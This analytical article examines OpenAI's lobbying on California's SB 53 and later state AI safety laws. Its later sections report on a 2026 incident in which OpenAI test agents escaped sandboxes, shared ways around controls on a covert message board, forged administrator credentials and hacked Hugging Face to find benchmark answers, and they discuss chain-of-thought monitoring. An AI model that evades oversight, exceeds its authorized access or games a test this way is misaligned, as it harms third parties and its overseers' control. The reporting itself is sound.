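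Kwon defended the subpoenas as a routine step in litigation. He argued that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether its competitors were working with Encode. He said that process servers are often off-duty deputies and that this one had called ahead. When people pointed to the request about SB 53, he answered that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers on each side then negotiate them down. He also wrote twice that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

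Kwon's first reply suggests that OpenAI was interested in the campaign for SB 53 itself, and that the request was more than careless boilerplate. He wrote that OpenAI had "been asking for some time" who was paying for Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and the bill. This weakens his explanation, but part of it is fair, because lawyers do often begin with broad demands and OpenAI does not seem to have pressed this one. Calvin said his side objected and never heard back, and Kwon said that Encode's lawyers had refused some requests and that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

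Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed that the subpoenas were routine. Nonprofits file amicus briefs all the time, he wrote, and it is highly unusual for a party to subpoena them for it. Encode was not a party to the case, and its brief already included information about its funding. Page had collaborated with several of the groups involved, so he was not a neutral observer. But he added that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least three other nonprofits, none of which had filed a brief in the Musk case. Kwon's account does not explain those subpoenas well.

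One of these was the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had also registered its support for SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote that he and the group had received subpoenas demanding every document they had about OpenAI's governance and investors. He said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish", but it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's position, and that the subpoena to the group did not mention SB 53.

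Kwon was right about that. Page found that all the subpoenaed nonprofits he knew of had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that Johnston, too, linked the subpoenas' timing to the restructuring, which regulators in California and Delaware were about to decide on. SB 53 looks like a secondary but deliberate target. According to Page, OpenAI asked another of the groups, LASST, about two other California bills in its subpoena, including SB 1047.

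Whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone is harder to establish. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he did not think this was much of an excuse. Kwon could have given that explanation but defended the requests instead. The effect on a three-person organization was considerable, and Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life.

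Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also uneasy. He wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He was speaking for himself and did not give his views on SB 53. He thought OpenAI had every reason to take part in debates about AI regulation, and he agreed that Musk was out to get the company. But he warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He recalled that the company had admitted and corrected its mistake in an earlier scandal over agreements that kept departing employees from criticizing it. Kwon neither admitted a mistake this time nor corrected one.

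At least one other OpenAI employee was already troubled by the lobbying. In early September, Transformer quoted the employee's private post expressing worry about "the vibes of what we've been putting out".

### OpenAI's response to the signing

When Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, OpenAI said it was "pleased to see" that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Fortune (2025), which reported the statement, noted that the company had not endorsed the bill. OpenAI also qualified its praise with the words "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic, by contrast, said it was proud to have supported the bill. Meta, which had not endorsed it either, called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation.

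OpenAI praised the law for leaving room for alignment with federal rules, the feature closest to what Lehane had asked for in August. It did not praise the safety frameworks, transparency reports or whistleblower protections, which make up most of the act. Newsom also favored alignment with federal rules, but he wrote in his *SB 53 Signing Message* that California should keep "the high bar established by SB 53".

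Lehane went a little further in a LinkedIn post soon afterward, claiming that OpenAI had worked to improve the bill and that the result was a clearer path to harmonizing California's standards with federal ones. He also wrote that the company supported a single federal approach, perhaps built on the work of CAISI, "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Calvin wrote that he had laughed out loud at the claim about improving the bill, and he told Goldman that the claim was one of his reasons for going public about the subpoenas.

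The most accurate description is that OpenAI tried to weaken SB 53 without formally opposing it, and accepted the law once it had passed. OpenAI asked the governor to let it satisfy the state's rules through agreements it had already made or announced, which would have left SB 53 in place but excused OpenAI from most of it. Kwon's phrase about comments for harmonization leaves out this effect, and "supported" is wrong for any time before the signing. "Opposed" is too strong if it means that OpenAI asked legislators to reject the bill or Newsom to veto it, since there is no public record that it did either. GovTech's "most vocal" is also wrong, because OpenAI's main public argument never named the bill.

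## How did OpenAI's position change between the signing and August 2026?

OpenAI's position on state AI laws began to change before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In May, the company endorsed an Illinois bill that was stricter than SB 53 and disavowed the most important part of a weaker bill it had supported a month earlier. But in August, after the break-in, OpenAI was still asking Massachusetts not to go much further than Illinois.

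### New York and the federal fight over state laws

For most of 2025, OpenAI wanted the federal government to limit state AI regulation. In March, Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government that would spare the companies "overly burdensome state laws", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had also supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to a later Fortune article (2025). Congress rejected the moratorium, and an attempt to add similar language to defense legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

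Congress had not blocked state AI laws, and President Trump then tried to do so by executive order. On December 11, 2025, he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify these laws and threatened to withhold federal money from states that regulated AI. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that no national standard existed yet and that Trump had not defined "minimally burdensome". Claims Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* reported that California legislators were determined to carry on. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

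New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) eight days after Trump's order, according to Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues' *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). New York legislators had passed a stricter version in June. Hochul proposed replacing it with the wording of SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The signed law leaves out the outside audits that an earlier version included.

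OpenAI welcomed the result. In a statement to the New York Times that IAPP quoted, Lehane said that a federal standard was still the best option but that combining "the Empire State with the Golden State" was "a big step in the right direction".

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that OpenAI had first helped to weaken the New York law, largely by pressing Hochul to match it to California's (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, May 2026). Lehane partly confirmed this in the same article, saying OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the two governors.

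Lehane's remark is also relevant to the unanswered question of who asked for the amendments to SB 53, because Newsom's office took part in the talks over them. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions. Lehane had reason to exaggerate his influence, and Newsom had reason to play it down. Neither side named a provision that OpenAI had changed.

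### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was accused of breaking it over a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to be rated "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they require. The rating meant that OpenAI thought the model could help someone cause significant harm by hacking.

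The Midas Project, one of the watchdog groups OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, argued that this rating triggered a commitment the company had not kept. According to Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Failing to follow the framework would also violate SB 53.

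OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

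Calvin replied on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was trying not to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes.

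The timing hurts OpenAI's defense. The company could have published a revised framework before the release, but it instead explained its reading in a report on the model that the reading exempted. If the original wording was ambiguous, the explanation was a clarification and probably not a violation. The attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine or lawsuit over the release has become public.

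Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. An outside auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had followed its framework, but California legislators had removed the audit requirement from the bill.

### Two bills in Illinois

In April 2026, Illinois legislators were considering two bills on AI catastrophes, and OpenAI backed the weaker one, SB 3444. That bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the protection covered harm from chemical, biological, radiological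 and nuclear weapons, and that the bill included no way to enforce the safety plan.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators in other states write AI liability bills, called this approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, said that when an activity is highly dangerous, the law typically disregards the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. A victim who had to prove intent or recklessness would find it very hard to win.

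SB 3444 also revived Lehane's 2025 idea of letting a federal agreement substitute for state requirements. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, a developer could qualify through an agreement giving the federal government access to its model for research and evaluation. Under the Illinois bill, such an agreement could have helped a company avoid paying damages for a mass-casualty event.

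Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, with provisions on safety plans and incident reporting. SB 3261 became SB 315 and gained the support of AI safety groups. By mid-May, OpenAI had endorsed it too. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", as Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported.

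Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She said the company had been "silent" on the liability protection and that some people had taken this as an endorsement. Her account is hard to believe, because the protection was the main thing the bill offered developers, and the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". In April, an OpenAI spokesperson had also told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach.

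SB 315 was a much bigger commitment. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the company is following its own safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate such audits for large AI developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois, New York and California laws as otherwise nearly identical. An obvious weakness of the audits is that an auditor cannot fault a company for having a weak framework.

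Transformer thought this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. Calvin told Politico he would have expected the company to push for an Illinois law without audits. He called its earlier lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard", but thought Illinois looked "more like a deliberate reset". Calvin was one of OpenAI's most persistent critics and spoke two months before the Hugging Face incident, so his judgment is good evidence that the incident did not start the change.

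### Leading the Future

OpenAI's own staff were also unhappy with its politics that spring. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one of them told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it directly to candidates.

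The group launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favored light regulation of AI. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, promised a "counterforce" to people who wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", Fortune reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records that Gizmodo cited. By The Tech Oversight Project's count, their $25 million made up about a third of the $75 million the group had raised by June 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

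In 2025, Leading the Future and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. In 2026, the super PAC and its affiliates focused on congressional elections. By July they had spent over $15 million in 10 Democratic House races and over $8 million in 18 Republican House and Senate races, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile of Lehane. They spent more than $8 million of this to defeat Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York, which he lost by just over 4,000 votes.

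Yet by June, Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act itself, and Build American AI had endorsed SB 315 after it passed. Both positions matched OpenAI's. Transformer noted that the endorsements put the super PAC in a difficult position with Andreessen Horowitz, which has long argued against state AI laws.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate and that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity. It added that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it.

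OpenAI's claim about donations fits the election records, but its post left out that Lehane had advised on the group's creation. When Transformer asked whether he had picked Vlasto to help lead the group, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it. Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, had texted Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". A Leading the Future spokesperson denied that OpenAI had ever given the groups money, and OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's, in which case even someone running part of the operation did not separate the two as OpenAI asks the public to do.

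OpenAI's ties to the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had formally opposed SB 53, bear more directly on the bill. Claims Journal listed OpenAI among the group's backers in January 2026. If OpenAI was already a backer in September 2025, it was helping to fund one of the bill's registered opponents. That would not prove that OpenAI shared the group's position, since Apple and Andreessen Horowitz also backed the group.

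### Reverse federalism

By May 2026, Lehane was calling OpenAI's approach to the states "reverse federalism". He told Politico that he wanted big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice. In a September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) added the final step, in which Congress would write that standard into federal law.

He began with California, New York and Illinois because he expected these heavily Democratic states to regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, and he said the open question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. Their laws could serve as templates for other Democratic states, while Republican states might emphasize children's safety more. By September, OpenAI had enlarged its state policy team and hired a Republican policy veteran to cover the Southeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team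 amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

Lehane modeled the plan on data privacy, where tech lobbyists had obtained near-identical laws in many states. The precedent is awkward because Congress never passed a federal privacy law, and privacy advocates regarded the state laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time.

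On July 15, before the Hugging Face break-in, Lehane (2026) published a fuller account, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He told states to align on published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that without "discipline" about these essentials, states would drift into "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He also wrote that states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, much as he had told Newsom a year earlier.

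OpenAI still feared a patchwork of state laws, but it now proposed a different remedy. In 2025, it had wanted Congress to block state laws, or states to excuse companies that had signed federal agreements. In 2026, it wanted states to pass laws, as long as the laws were similar. The change matters because companies have to obey those laws even if Congress never acts. But OpenAI could also use its demand for similar laws against any state that wanted a stricter law than the others.

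Calvin was unimpressed by the name. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote on X in August, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He had a point, since American states often copy one another's laws and Congress sometimes follows. Lehane himself used the phrase "laboratories of democracy" when he encouraged states to experiment in other areas, such as youth protection and AI education. But his plan differs from ordinary federalism because it insists that states agree on frontier safety, where they would normally be free to differ.

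The last step still depended on Congress. In mid-2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Trahan's office. Lehane had called the congressional proposals a "productive step forward", but Congress was still deadlocked in August.

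### Massachusetts

An economic development bill in Massachusetts soon tested how much stricter a state could be before OpenAI objected. The House version, H 5227, required annual audits similar to those in Illinois. Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association, resisted even this, writing in July comments that the audits raised "significant practical and implementation concerns" (CCIA and SIIA, 2026).

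The Massachusetts Senate's amendment of July 23, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), kept the annual audits and added a public report on catastrophic risk, which companies would have to update at least every 180 days. The report would cover models that a company used only internally if they were materially more capable than anything it had released. SB 53 requires only confidential summaries of the risk from internal use.

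The senate also wanted outside experts to evaluate the models themselves at least every 120 days. Evaluators would have access to a company's most capable models and assess how far those models could automate AI research. They would have to publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with the company's risk report. This is much more demanding than the Illinois audit, which a company can pass by following a weak plan.

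OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts senate's language in letters to legislators on August 18 and 19, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarized reporting by The Information. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI recommended annual audits on the Illinois model and warned that "fragmented oversight" around the country would be an "unhappy result". Google also opposed the senate's language, while Anthropic and Encode supported it.

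In his September post, Lehane said OpenAI preferred the federal government to require technical assessments because it could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The senate's timetable partly supports this argument, because evaluations could begin on January 1, 2027, but the state's attorney general would have up to a year after the act took effect to develop standards for evaluators. The security concern is weaker, since the amendment would let companies restrict copying and require evaluators to work on company premises.

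Lehane also listed "independent audits" in Massachusetts among the state measures that OpenAI had supported, alongside SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. He was right about Massachusetts but left out the company's objection to the model evaluations. He wrote in the same post that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", a looser view than the one he had taken in July. OpenAI had sent its letters to Massachusetts weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and days before it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development.

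## Why did SB 53 not require a report of the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's position was that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. Most of the law's reporting duty applies only when someone is injured or the damage is enormous, and the break-in injured no one. OpenAI was still testing the models, but that did not exempt it, because the duty also covers models that a company has never released.

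### The break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of what happened. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack when working as agents, able to run code and pursue long tasks on their own. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards it applies to its public products so that it could see the models' full ability. It ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet.

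The trouble began two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal software service. On May 26, an agent reached the internet without permission. Agents that were supposed to work separately began using the service as a message board, where they shared ways around OpenAI's controls. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and the hacking tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had rebuilt it and were back online.

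Many of the agents were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They first got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and then into Hugging Face's servers, where they took credentials and a limited amount of private data. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

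Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Others declined to take part. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's grading program looked for, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the program would also check how they had found it.

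From July 13 to July 19, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers.

### How each company disclosed it

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion "end to end" and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It had rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible.

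OpenAI did not know either. A security alert on July 19 led its staff to the agents' activity, and on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, they connected it to Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and published its first post about the attack on July 21. In that post, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had sought the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database.

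The post did not mention the events of May and June. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* on July 24 that Helen Toner, executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27 that ran to 23 pages when printed. The next day, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post, disclosing among other things that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's full technical report followed on August 26, along with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations.

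### The incident under SB 53's four definitions

OpenAI described the model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was almost certainly large enough to count as a frontier model. The company's duty to report therefore depended on whether the events fit one of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI has not reported that the agents took any model weights, although they gained administrator access to some of its research computers. Even if they had copied its most capable model, SB 53's clause on stolen weights would not have applied, because nobody was injured.

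The agents' conduct matches two types listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell far short of the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

It is hard to say that a risk of a billion-dollar loss has materialized when the loss has not occurred. But someone could read this clause more aggressively, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a *risk* of harm on that scale. On that reading, once such a risk leads to an attack, any resulting harm is reportable, however small.

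SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes an injury, so without one it doesn't matter whether the incident qualified as a loss of control. The law does not define the term, but agents that escape isolation, organize themselves and attack another company would fit most people's understanding of it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that showed the possibility of loss-of-control incidents, which leaves open whether this was one.

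Oddly, a runaway model that broke one person's arm would trigger the loss-of-control clause, but one that destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone would not. The second case would not trigger the catastrophic-harm clause either, because $900 million is below its threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that companies must generally report a loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". That would be a sensible rule, but California's loss-of-control clause does not cover damage without injury.

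**Deception.** The last definition does not require any harm, and it is arguable whether the incident met it. That depends on whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents plainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used deception to do it. The best evidence of deception is that on July 13 they forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services. This resembles deceiving a building's owner by entering with a forged pass. The agents also communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorized and did not know how to monitor.

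On the other hand, much of what the agents did involved breaking into systems rather than deceiving people. They exploited software flaws, and OpenAI's account does not describe them lying to its staff. They also did little to hide their intentions, writing openly about the attack in their chains of thought, the running notes a model produces as it works through a problem. OpenAI has systems that scan these notes for misbehavior, but it was not running them on this test. When it later ran its current system on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

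The clause's exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not have helped OpenAI. The break-in happened during an evaluation, but ExploitGym is designed to test whether a model can exploit the software it is given, not to elicit deception of the developer. The exception also does not cover training runs, where some of the earlier misconduct took place.

The remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and its agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers. Many companies rely on models and data that Hugging Face hosts, so an attacker who used that access destructively might have done damage far beyond one company. But these agents were trying to get test answers. Forlini reported that, according to Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee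 who worked on its technical report, the agent requested only a simulation whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services. The law also requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, but most of the evidence of danger comes from the agents' skill at hacking.

The incident probably did not meet the deception clause, mainly because "deceptive techniques" does not describe what the agents did very well. But a lawyer could credibly argue the opposite, particularly about the forged credentials.

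OpenAI still had other duties under SB 53. The attorney general could seek a fine if the company broke a commitment in its safety framework, even though the incident was not reportable. Officials might also learn about the incident from OpenAI's confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but these could arrive up to three months later and would include only what the company's assessments covered.

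### What California officials have said

The state sided with OpenAI. Pho reported on September 9 that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The Next Web, citing Politico, had already described the incident as outside the disclosure and enforcement rules then in force.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who knew SB 53's definitions well from chairing the Assembly committee that reviewed it in 2025, was more cautious. Her office wrote in *ASSURE Act* (2026), a December 7 page introducing her bill to strengthen SB 53, that it was "unclear" whether the Hugging Face attack or any other incident of the past year had met the law's reporting threshold. As a result, much of what the public knew had come from companies that chose to share it.

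Her description is more accurate than the state's if the deception clause is as uncertain as it looks. Her caution is also more credible because she could have won support for a new bill more easily by claiming that the old law plainly missed the hack. Uncertainty is a serious defect in a reporting law because the company that caused an incident is the first to decide whether it qualifies, and it can resolve any doubt in its own favor. The attorney general can sue over a failure to report, but a court is unlikely to impose a large fine on a company whose reading of the law the state shares.

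### The wording that legislators removed in 2025

SB 53's definitions were broader in the summer of 2025 than in the final law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the July 8 draft for a hearing on July 16. The table compares the draft's definition of a critical safety incident with the one that became law.

| | Draft of July 8, 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Only if death or bodily injury results |
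| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any deception to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

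In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That description best fits the clause on model weights, which required no harm in the July draft. San Francisco Public Press's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) dates that change to September 5, a week before the Assembly passed the bill.

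The change to the loss-of-control clause mattered more for the Hugging Face incident. The July draft of that clause already required harm, but damage to money or property was enough, with no minimum amount. Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to pay for repairs and an investigation, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under that wording. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control, because it was able to stop the test runs once it noticed the problem, or that "rights in money or property" did not include the cost of cleaning up. Neither argument looks strong. The first is weakened by the fact that the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19.

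The draft's deception clause would also have made a report somewhat more likely, because OpenAI could not have declined to report on the ground that catastrophic risk had not increased. It would still have been unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone. The weights clause would have made a difference only if the agents had gained access to the weights of one of OpenAI's own models.

The harm requirement only partly explains why SB 53 did not require a report. If legislators had kept that requirement but continued to count property damage, the law would probably have covered the hack.

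Some people saw the problem at the time. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen model weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities, partly because a theft could be a sign that a company was losing control of a model. She preferred the bill New York's legislature had passed that June, which covered incidents that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A spokesperson for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The bill as passed might well have covered the Hugging Face incident, but Governor Hochul later had much of it rewritten to match SB 53.

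A harm requirement is fairly easy to apply, because a company can usually tell whether someone has been injured, while an "increased risk" is a matter of judgment. The requirement also keeps minor events from overwhelming a small state office. OpenAI mentioned in July that its models had accessed a few outside accounts during other tests, and under a broad rule it might have had to report each case. But the requirement fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, legislators wanted incident reports to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and they named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers. If the authorities hear about a loss of control only after an injury, they learn little about emerging risks.

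### Would SB 1047 have worked better?

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Newsom's veto of his original bill, SB 1047. Pho reported Wiener's view that Newsom should have accepted that bill and that settling for a narrower law was a mistake.

The text of SB 1047 largely supports him on reporting. An early version, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to a new state division. The version Newsom vetoed would have required them to report to the attorney general within 72 hours. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both describe what happened at OpenAI, and neither requires an injury or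 a deception.

Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident increased the risk of a critical harm. The bill limited that term to mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of conduct, and comparably severe threats to public safety. The agents did nothing on that scale, but an incident only had to increase the risk of such harm, and a model attacking a real company without human direction is good evidence of increased risk. The state would therefore have had a much stronger case for demanding a report under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

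A required report might not have come sooner than OpenAI's public announcement. A 72-hour deadline counted from the July 19 alert would have fallen on July 22, the day after OpenAI went public. An earlier report would have depended on someone at OpenAI recognizing the importance of what a team had seen in late May. A legal duty to report might have encouraged that team to raise the matter with more senior staff, but it is impossible to know.

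It is harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, explains that the bill would have required a developer to write, publish and follow a reasonable plan for preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm. That plan, and the cybersecurity protections that the bill required before training began, might have led OpenAI to isolate its test systems better. However, the bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when they attacked Hugging Face. The required protections were also mainly meant to keep people from stealing or misusing a model, whereas OpenAI's problem was what its models did by themselves.

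Wiener's comparison also leaves out a middle option, the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which would probably have required a report of the hack too. Wiener was the bill's author when legislators narrowed it, though he may have had little choice, since he needed Newsom's signature. The wording that left out the Hugging Face incident came from the negotiations over SB 53 a year after Newsom's veto, which did not determine how the bill would define an incident.

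### Hugging Face's call for mandatory disclosure

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration when it first came forward. His statement, which OpenAI included in its July 21 post, also said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. On August 3, after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, he called for the law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web. OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law 18 days later.

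His company's experience explains the demand. Hugging Face had caught the intruder, ended the attack and analyzed more than 17,000 of its recorded actions, but it still could not tell who had built the model. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose user had got around the safeguards, or one that anyone could download. For five days after its public announcement, Hugging Face was investigating without knowing who the developer was, and it found out because OpenAI discovered the connection and chose to share it.

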